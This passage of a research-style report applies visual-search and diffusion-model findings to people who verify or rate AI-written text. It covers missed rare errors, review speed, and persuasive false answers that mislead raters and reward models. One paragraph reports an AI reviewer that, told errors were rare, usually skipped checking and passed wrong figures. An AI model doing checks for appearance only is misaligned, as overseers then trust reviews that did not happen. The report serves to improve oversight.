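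People also give up a search sooner when they are used to finding targets quickly. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* tested this by secretly inserting targets into displays while people were searching. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on empty displays over three seconds sooner than in a control experiment. They also inspected fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds. A team that plants only obvious errors, which verifiers find quickly, could therefore teach them to stop looking too early.

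Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for missed rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they compared targets that appeared in 10% and 50% of displays and attributed the misses to lapses of attention. If they are right, breaks and shorter shifts would help verifiers more than instructions to search for longer.

### After the first error

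A verifier who only has to accept or reject an answer can stop at the first error, but one who has to list or correct every error must keep looking. People often miss a second target after finding a first. Radiologists have studied this problem, called "satisfaction of search", for more than 50 years. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence from radiology and psychology. In an experiment reported in *Great expectations*, people found both targets in only 53% to 56% of the displays that contained two.

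The old name, "satisfaction of search", implies that people stop looking because they are satisfied with their first find. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* rejects this explanation, citing work by Berbaum and colleagues on radiologists. But Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, report evidence that people stopped early in a new task, where they looked for faint faces hidden in photographs of natural scenes. The cause may differ between tasks.

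A verifier who stops after finding one error is especially likely to miss others if errors come in clusters. An answer with one invented reference is probably more likely to contain another, so a verifier who is correcting the answer should search the rest more thoroughly after finding the first.

### Remedies that have worked

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. That remedy inserted short runs with many targets and gave feedback only during those runs, which probably led people to expect more targets afterwards. It also increased false alarms, and a similar scheme might do the same with verifiers.

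Changing the question verifiers answer looks like a promising way to help them catch rare errors. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people picked the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not a target was present. Across three experiments with 125 adults in total, this greatly reduced the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. A verifier could similarly name the most doubtful claim in every answer before giving a verdict. They would then have to examine at least part of each answer, though they could still pick a claim from the opening paragraph without reading further.

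Pay can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so planted errors may be more useful for measuring misses than for preventing them.

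A second look finds less than it would if the two looks were independent. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. In one condition, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if the misses were independent. If errors in text behave the same way, two readings in the earlier example would miss about 7.5% of errors instead of 4%.

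### Reading speed and defects found

Like verifiers, programmers who inspect code search a long document for errors. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed developers' reviews of their own programs, in sets of 371 and 246. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of defects, even after allowing for differences in developers' ability. Careful review still misses many defects. In data from courses that taught the same method, *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that reviews of program designs caught 53% of the defects introduced at that stage.

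In a software vendor's study of code review at a company, reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they had more than 200 lines to inspect, according to CM Crossroads. But the study counted only the defects that reviewers found, so longer pieces of code may have contained fewer defects per line. Planting a known number of errors would avoid this problem.

When passages were repeated, proofreaders sped up without overlooking more misspellings, so speed alone doesn't determine what people miss. This may not hold for false figures, since a false figure, unlike a misspelled word, can look normal on its own.

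### People who work with AI drafts

Lijo restates the results of an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them were right. Those with GPT-4 alone took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right.

Over-trust would produce this pattern, since people who think errors are rare check less. But Lijo notes that participants might have checked little because a wrong answer had little consequence for them. The times cover the whole task, so they don't show how long anyone spent checking.

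In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work, experts needed 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work that took 404 minutes to produce. The calculation of time saved assumes that they caught every fault. A study of checking would need to record how long people spent checking and audit the work they accepted for missed errors.

Lijo also ran such an audit with an AI model as the reviewer. The model's task was to check company figures in drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, it let no errors through, but when told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing and let an error through in 22.5% of drafts. The prompt stated the costs of checking and of errors, so the result shows how the model followed its instructions and is not evidence about people.

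### From images to documents

Several steps from the image experiments to AI-written text remain untested:

- **Time per item.** Fleck and Mitroff's participants took under three seconds per picture. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and a 2003 study found no significant effect of rarity on their accuracy. Later studies of radiologists and airport screeners did find one, so slower work may weaken the effect without removing it.
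- **Knowing the target.** People in these experiments knew what a tool looked like. A verifier may have to look up a claim before they can recognise it as false.
- **Order of search.** Readers who quit early mostly leave the end of a text unread, whereas people can look anywhere first in a picture.
- **Errors that have no single location.** A missing condition or a contradiction between two passages has no close equivalent in a search for one object.

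A rating team could test how the rarity of errors affects verifiers by giving one group a set of answers in which 5% contain errors and another group a set in which 50% do. Both groups should see the same faulty answers and receive no feedback. If verifiers miss 40% of errors when they are rare and 20% when they are common, about 80 faulty answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first group would have to check 1,600 answers, which would take 133 hours at five minutes each, and the second would have to check 160. These figures assume that judgments are independent.

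## Checking whether these models apply to rating long AI-written text

Ratcliff and McKoon intend the diffusion model for single-stage decisions that take up to about 1.5 seconds on average. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists two further assumptions, that people accumulate information continuously and that the parameters stay constant over time. A rater who spends four minutes on a pair of answers takes about 160 times as long as the upper limit and probably violates the other assumptions too.

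The time limit is the least serious of these problems, because the formulas work equally well in seconds or minutes. Long decisions are a problem mainly because they are more likely to involve several stages or a change of approach.

### Slower decisions and written material

Lerche and Voss (2017), in *Experimental validation of the diffusion model based on a slow response time paradigm*, challenged the limit with a two-choice task that took people several seconds per trial. Across three experiments, they varied four things that should each affect a different parameter of the model: the difficulty of the items (drift rate), the instructions to be fast or accurate (boundary), the movement needed to respond (non-decision time) and the payoffs for the two answers (starting point). The results resembled those from fast tasks, and Lerche and Voss favour extending the model to slower ones. Their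 later study with two colleagues, *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence*, used 18 tasks, half of them classed as slow, including mazes and equations.

The model has also fitted judgments about sentences. In *Time-pressure Does Not Alter the Bias Towards the Canonical Interpretation of Quantifiers*, Potthoff, Ramotowska and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 43 people who each judged 300 pairs of short Dutch sentences. The first sentence might be "Most of the A's are B" and the second "63% of the A's are B", with made-up words for A and B. Participants then said whether the first sentence was true. They were asked to work quickly in some blocks and carefully in others. In the best-fitting model, the instructions changed only the boundary.

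That supports using the diffusion model for simple checks of one statement against another. But each item was only two short sentences, and the analysis dropped responses that took more than five seconds. Time pressure can also change how people interpret language. Potthoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Bott and Noveck in which hurried people more often took "some" to mean "some and possibly all".

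In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) studied a task closer to rating. They gave 102 Colombian students 30 written scenarios and asked whether they would rather consult an AI system or a person. Students answered on a slider from 0 (AI) to 100 (person). The fitted drift rate averaged −1.26 for factual questions (towards AI) and 0.70 for social ones (towards a person). The starting point was close to neutral.

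This shows that researchers can fit the model to choices about written scenarios, but it is weak evidence that the parameters measure what they are meant to. Non-decision time was estimated at about 2.4, presumably in seconds, which is long enough to read only about ten words at a normal speed. Most of the reading time must therefore have been treated as time spent weighing evidence. Non-decision time was also fixed across students and scenarios, while the drift rate and boundary could vary, so a slow reader could look cautious.

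The paper's main check was a correlation of 0.74 between drift rates and slider positions. But the model estimated the drift rates from choices that were also based on the slider, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. The paper lists predictive checks among its methods but doesn't report their results.

### What a good fit does not prove

Other processes can produce the same choices and response times as a diffusion process. In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) simulated decision-makers who never add up evidence. One type ignores all evidence until a single piece is strong enough to decide on. A rater doing the same would read until one passage is striking enough, then pick an answer based on that passage alone.

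A rater who acts on the first strong impression, instead of adding impressions up, also trades speed for accuracy. Suppose each passage leaves an impression that averages 0.5 in favour of the better answer, with a standard deviation of 1. A rater who acts on the first impression stronger than 1, in either direction, is right 82% of the time after an average of 2.7 passages. Waiting for an impression stronger than 2 raises accuracy to 91% but takes an average of 13.7 passages. A rater who added up the same impressions would reach 91% after about four.

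The EZ-diffusion equations can give plausible results for a rater who does not accumulate evidence. Suppose a rater has 0.5 minutes of non-decision time, then waits for a striking passage, with exponentially distributed waiting times that average one minute. If the rater is right 88% of the time, the equations give a drift rate of 0.76, a boundary of 1.31 and a non-decision time of 0.20 minutes. A manager could not tell from these numbers that the rater keeps no running total of evidence and so has no boundary for it to reach.

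Distinguishing the two processes takes a large amount of data. When Stine and colleagues simulated 200 data sets of 120 trials each, 181 gave no strong support to either model. With 1,200 trials each, 63 of the 200 were still unclear. With 12,000, all but one clearly favoured the correct model.

A better experiment can reduce this problem. Stine and colleagues had six people judge moving dots, and measured non-decision time separately by having them respond as fast as possible to unmistakable motion. They then used each person's self-paced choices to predict accuracy when the experimenter set the viewing time. The model without accumulation failed at least one test for every person. The standard model did well for three people and had mixed results for the others. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* (Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues, 2023) also argues that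 people and animals add up evidence in such tasks. These studies don't show whether raters add up evidence across several paragraphs.

### Evidence that comes in reading order

Because the standard model has a constant drift rate, Boag et al. advise that a stimulus should not change in strength or direction during a trial. The evidence in a long text changes in both ways as a rater reads. A rater comparing two answers may read several paragraphs that favour neither, then an invented reference that counts heavily against answer A, then a paragraph in which answer B is worse.

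If a rater stops before the end of a text, the fitted drift rate describes only the passages they read. Raters who become more careful and read further see different evidence, so their drift rate may change along with their boundary. This could look like a failure of selective influence even if the instructions changed only their caution.

The boundary is also harder to estimate when evidence arrives in lumps. Suppose every useful fact moves the running total by 0.8 and 70% of facts favour the better answer. Raters with boundaries of 0.9 and 1.5 both need a lead of two facts, and both are right 84% of the time. A rater with a boundary of 1.7 needs a lead of three facts and is right 93% of the time. A small change in caution could therefore have no effect on one set of texts and a large effect on another.

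A rating team can randomise which answer comes first and fit the two orders separately. Some models let the evidence change over time, but Boag et al. warn that they require a lot of computing. These models would also need a record of what each rater had read at each moment.

### Reading, re-reading and interruptions

Raters spend most of their time reading, and longer texts take longer whatever their quality. Suppose Ana reads at 238 words per minute and the total length of each pair of texts has a standard deviation of 238 words, so her reading time has a standard deviation of one minute. If all of her reading time counts as non-decision time, it raises the variance of her response times from 0.34 to 1.34. The EZ equations would then give a drift rate of 0.71 and a boundary of 1.41, although both are 1. The variation in text length alone would make her seem less able and more cautious than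 she is.

The team can let non-decision time depend on the number of words and on each rater's reading speed. This works less well if raters skip the ends of texts, because subtracting the time for a full reading would then remove some of the time they spent deciding. A record of what they read would give a better correction.

The model assumes that each further minute brings new evidence with independent noise, but someone who misunderstands a paragraph may misunderstand it again on re-reading. Combining two readings raises d′ by 41% if their errors are independent, but by only 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A model fitted to first readings would therefore overestimate the benefit of more time.

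Looking up a claim also takes time, but unlike a break, it can give the rater better evidence. The team should log look-ups and analyse the items that involved them separately, because dropping those items would probably remove many of the hardest ones.

### Few items and no agreed answer

Raters on a crowdwork platform may judge only ten pairs each, whereas a laboratory participant may judge hundreds of similar items. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, for example, tests a diffusion model of judgments based on several cues, using data from two experiments in which each person completed 246 trials. The EZ equations have no finite solution when a rater makes no errors, and someone who is right 88% of the time has a 28% chance of making none in ten pairs.

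Pooling data across raters helps if they share some items. *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* applied a latent-trait diffusion model, which treats ability and caution as personal traits, to ability tests and a mock exam. If raters have ten items each, such a model may describe the group well but give little information about any one person.

When raters judge preferences, nobody knows which picks are errors. A team can still fit the model by assigning one boundary to each answer, but the sign of the drift rate then shows which answer the rater prefers, not whether the rater is right. Testing speed–accuracy predictions requires a separate measure of accuracy, such as the pick the same rater makes after a much longer reading.

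Raters may also disagree about what makes an answer good. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers use people to evaluate long AI-written text. Only about half of the papers included guidelines for the raters or justified the qualities they rated. If half the raters judge accuracy and favour A (v = 1), while the others judge style and favour B (v = −1), picks will split evenly, as they would for an exact tie. With a boundary of 1, these raters take 0.76 minutes on average, compared with 1.00 for a tie. A team that pools their picks will estimate a drift rate of zero and mistake a disagreement about standards for a hard item. Clearer guidelines and repeated judgments by the same raters would help separate the two.

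### Judgments with several stages

A rater may decide whether answer A is accurate, then whether answer B is, and then whether B's better explanation outweighs a minor error. The standard model instead describes a single process that ends in one response.

Suppose Ana compares two answers on three separate questions and picks the one that wins at least two. Her drift rate and boundary are both 1 for each question. She will be right 96% of the time and spend 2.28 minutes weighing evidence. The EZ equations would give a drift rate of about 1.0, a boundary of about 1.6 and a decision time of 1.43 minutes. The other 51 seconds of deliberation would appear as non-decision time.

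Ratcliff and McKoon describe a way to detect an extra stage. If the model can fit two conditions only when non-decision time differs between them, the difference estimates how long the extra stage takes. A team could compare a form that asks only about accuracy with one that asks for an overall preference. Extra reading could also lengthen non-decision time, so both conditions should use the same texts. Asking each question on its own screen would give a separate response time for each stage, but it might change how raters reach their overall view.

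### Persuasive text that is wrong

All of these departures distort the estimates, but the prediction that more careful raters make fewer errors usually still holds. Persuasive false text can reverse this pattern by leading raters towards the wrong answer, which makes the drift rate negative. The table uses a drift rate of −0.3 per minute and assumes that raters err independently.

| Boundary | Right | Mean decision time | Two raters agree | Majority of five right |
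|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.97 min | 54% | 24% |
| 2 | 23% | 3.58 min | 64% | 8% |
| 4 | 8% | 11.1 min | 85% | 0.5% |

Agreement rises as accuracy falls, so a team that judged its raters by agreement would think the raters were improving. Average accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose one item in ten has this negative drift rate and the rest have a drift rate of 1. Raising the boundary from 1 to 2 increases overall accuracy from 83% to 91%, but the misleading items' share of errors rises from 38% to 83%. A reward model trained on the more careful picks would learn from fewer errors, but most of them would favour persuasive false answers.

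A rater who starts out leaning towards the wrong answer can look similar at first. With a drift rate of +0.3, a boundary of 1 and a starting point halfway to the wrong boundary, the rater is right 37% of the time. If the boundary rises to 2 and the starting point stays where it was, accuracy rises to 65%.

When the drift rate is negative, care helps only if it changes the evidence the rater gathers. Suppose accuracy contributes 0.3 per minute towards the right answer and polished writing contributes 0.6 towards the wrong one. If the team could remove the effect of the polish, the drift rate would rise from −0.3 to +0.3, and a rater with a boundary of 2 would be right 77% of the time instead of 23%. Plain formatting might remove some of this effect, but a confident tone would remain.

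Looking up a doubtful claim could also reverse the drift, and the model predicts that doing so early works better. If checking a source gives a drift rate of 0.5 and the boundary is 2, a rater who starts with the source will be right 88% of the time, compared with 77% for a rater whose running total has already reached −0.6.

In the February 2026 study of news items by Shevchenko and colleagues, students gave false items lower accuracy ratings when the text stayed on the screen, so this evidence does not show a general reversal. But the items were only a few sentences long, which left little room for a misleading argument, and a few of them could have become more convincing with time even though the average rating was lower.

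A team can test this by collecting persuasive false answers and randomly assigning a short or a long reading time. If the judgments were independent, about 220 for each reading time would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 35% to 23%. The team should report results for these answers separately from results for ordinary ones. If accuracy falls with more time, the team should give raters sources or expert help before asking them to read more carefully.

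### Tests to run before trusting a fitted parameter

1. Simulate raters who read, skip text and take breaks, using the number of items that each real rater judges. Check whether the fit recovers the drift rates and boundaries used in the simulation.
2. Measure reading time and handling time separately, and use those values in the fit. Separate screens can help with reading time, and pairs in which one answer is obviously on the wrong subject can help with handling time.
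3. Fit the model to self-paced picks, then predict accuracy when a signal interrupts the rater. For the rater who waits for one striking passage, the EZ estimates predict about 75% accuracy at a signal one minute after the item appears. If that rater guesses whenever nothing striking has appeared, the true figure is 65%. About 160 interrupted judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from the prediction.
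4. Change one feature of the task at a time, as Lerche and Voss did. Harder items should lower the drift rate, and instructions to be careful should raise the boundary. Neutral filler should mainly lengthen the reading time.
5. Compare the fastest and slowest tenths of the answers. In Ratcliff and McKoon's account, a lower drift rate typically slows the slow end about four times as much as the fast end, while a higher boundary slows it about twice as much. These ratios depend on the parameters, so the team should simulate the ones it expects.
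6. Fit a rival model in which one striking passage decides the answer. If it predicts new data equally well, don't interpret the drift rate as the speed of adding up evidence.
7. Estimate each rater's parameters from two random halves of their items. If the halves rank the raters differently, the estimates are too unstable for decisions about individuals.
8. Look for known-answer items on which accuracy stays below 50% even with plenty of time, and model them separately.

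If the third or fourth test fails, the team should rely on measured accuracy instead of the model's forecasts.

### Which predictions need the full model

The predictions in the middle column assume only that useful evidence tends to build up as people read. Some don't require even that, since a rater who waits for one striking passage also becomes more accurate with time. The last column depends on the diffusion model's formulas and on parameters that have passed the tests above.

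| Subject | Needs only that evidence builds up with time | Needs the full diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | More time raises accuracy on ordinary items, with smaller gains later | Accuracy at a time limit the team hasn't tested |
| Hard items | Raters take longer and make more errors | The exact time needed for a given accuracy |
| Comparing raters | A rater who is both slower and less accurate on the same items gathers evidence less well | Separate numbers for ability and caution |
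| Pay | Fining errors gives raters a reason to read for longer | The best boundary under a particular pay rule |
| Preference strength | Quicker picks tend to reflect stronger preferences on similar texts, though the signal in MultiPref was very weak | Dividing the average pick by the average decision time |
| Misleading text | More reading can make more raters choose the wrong answer | A fall from 35% to 23% when the boundary doubles |
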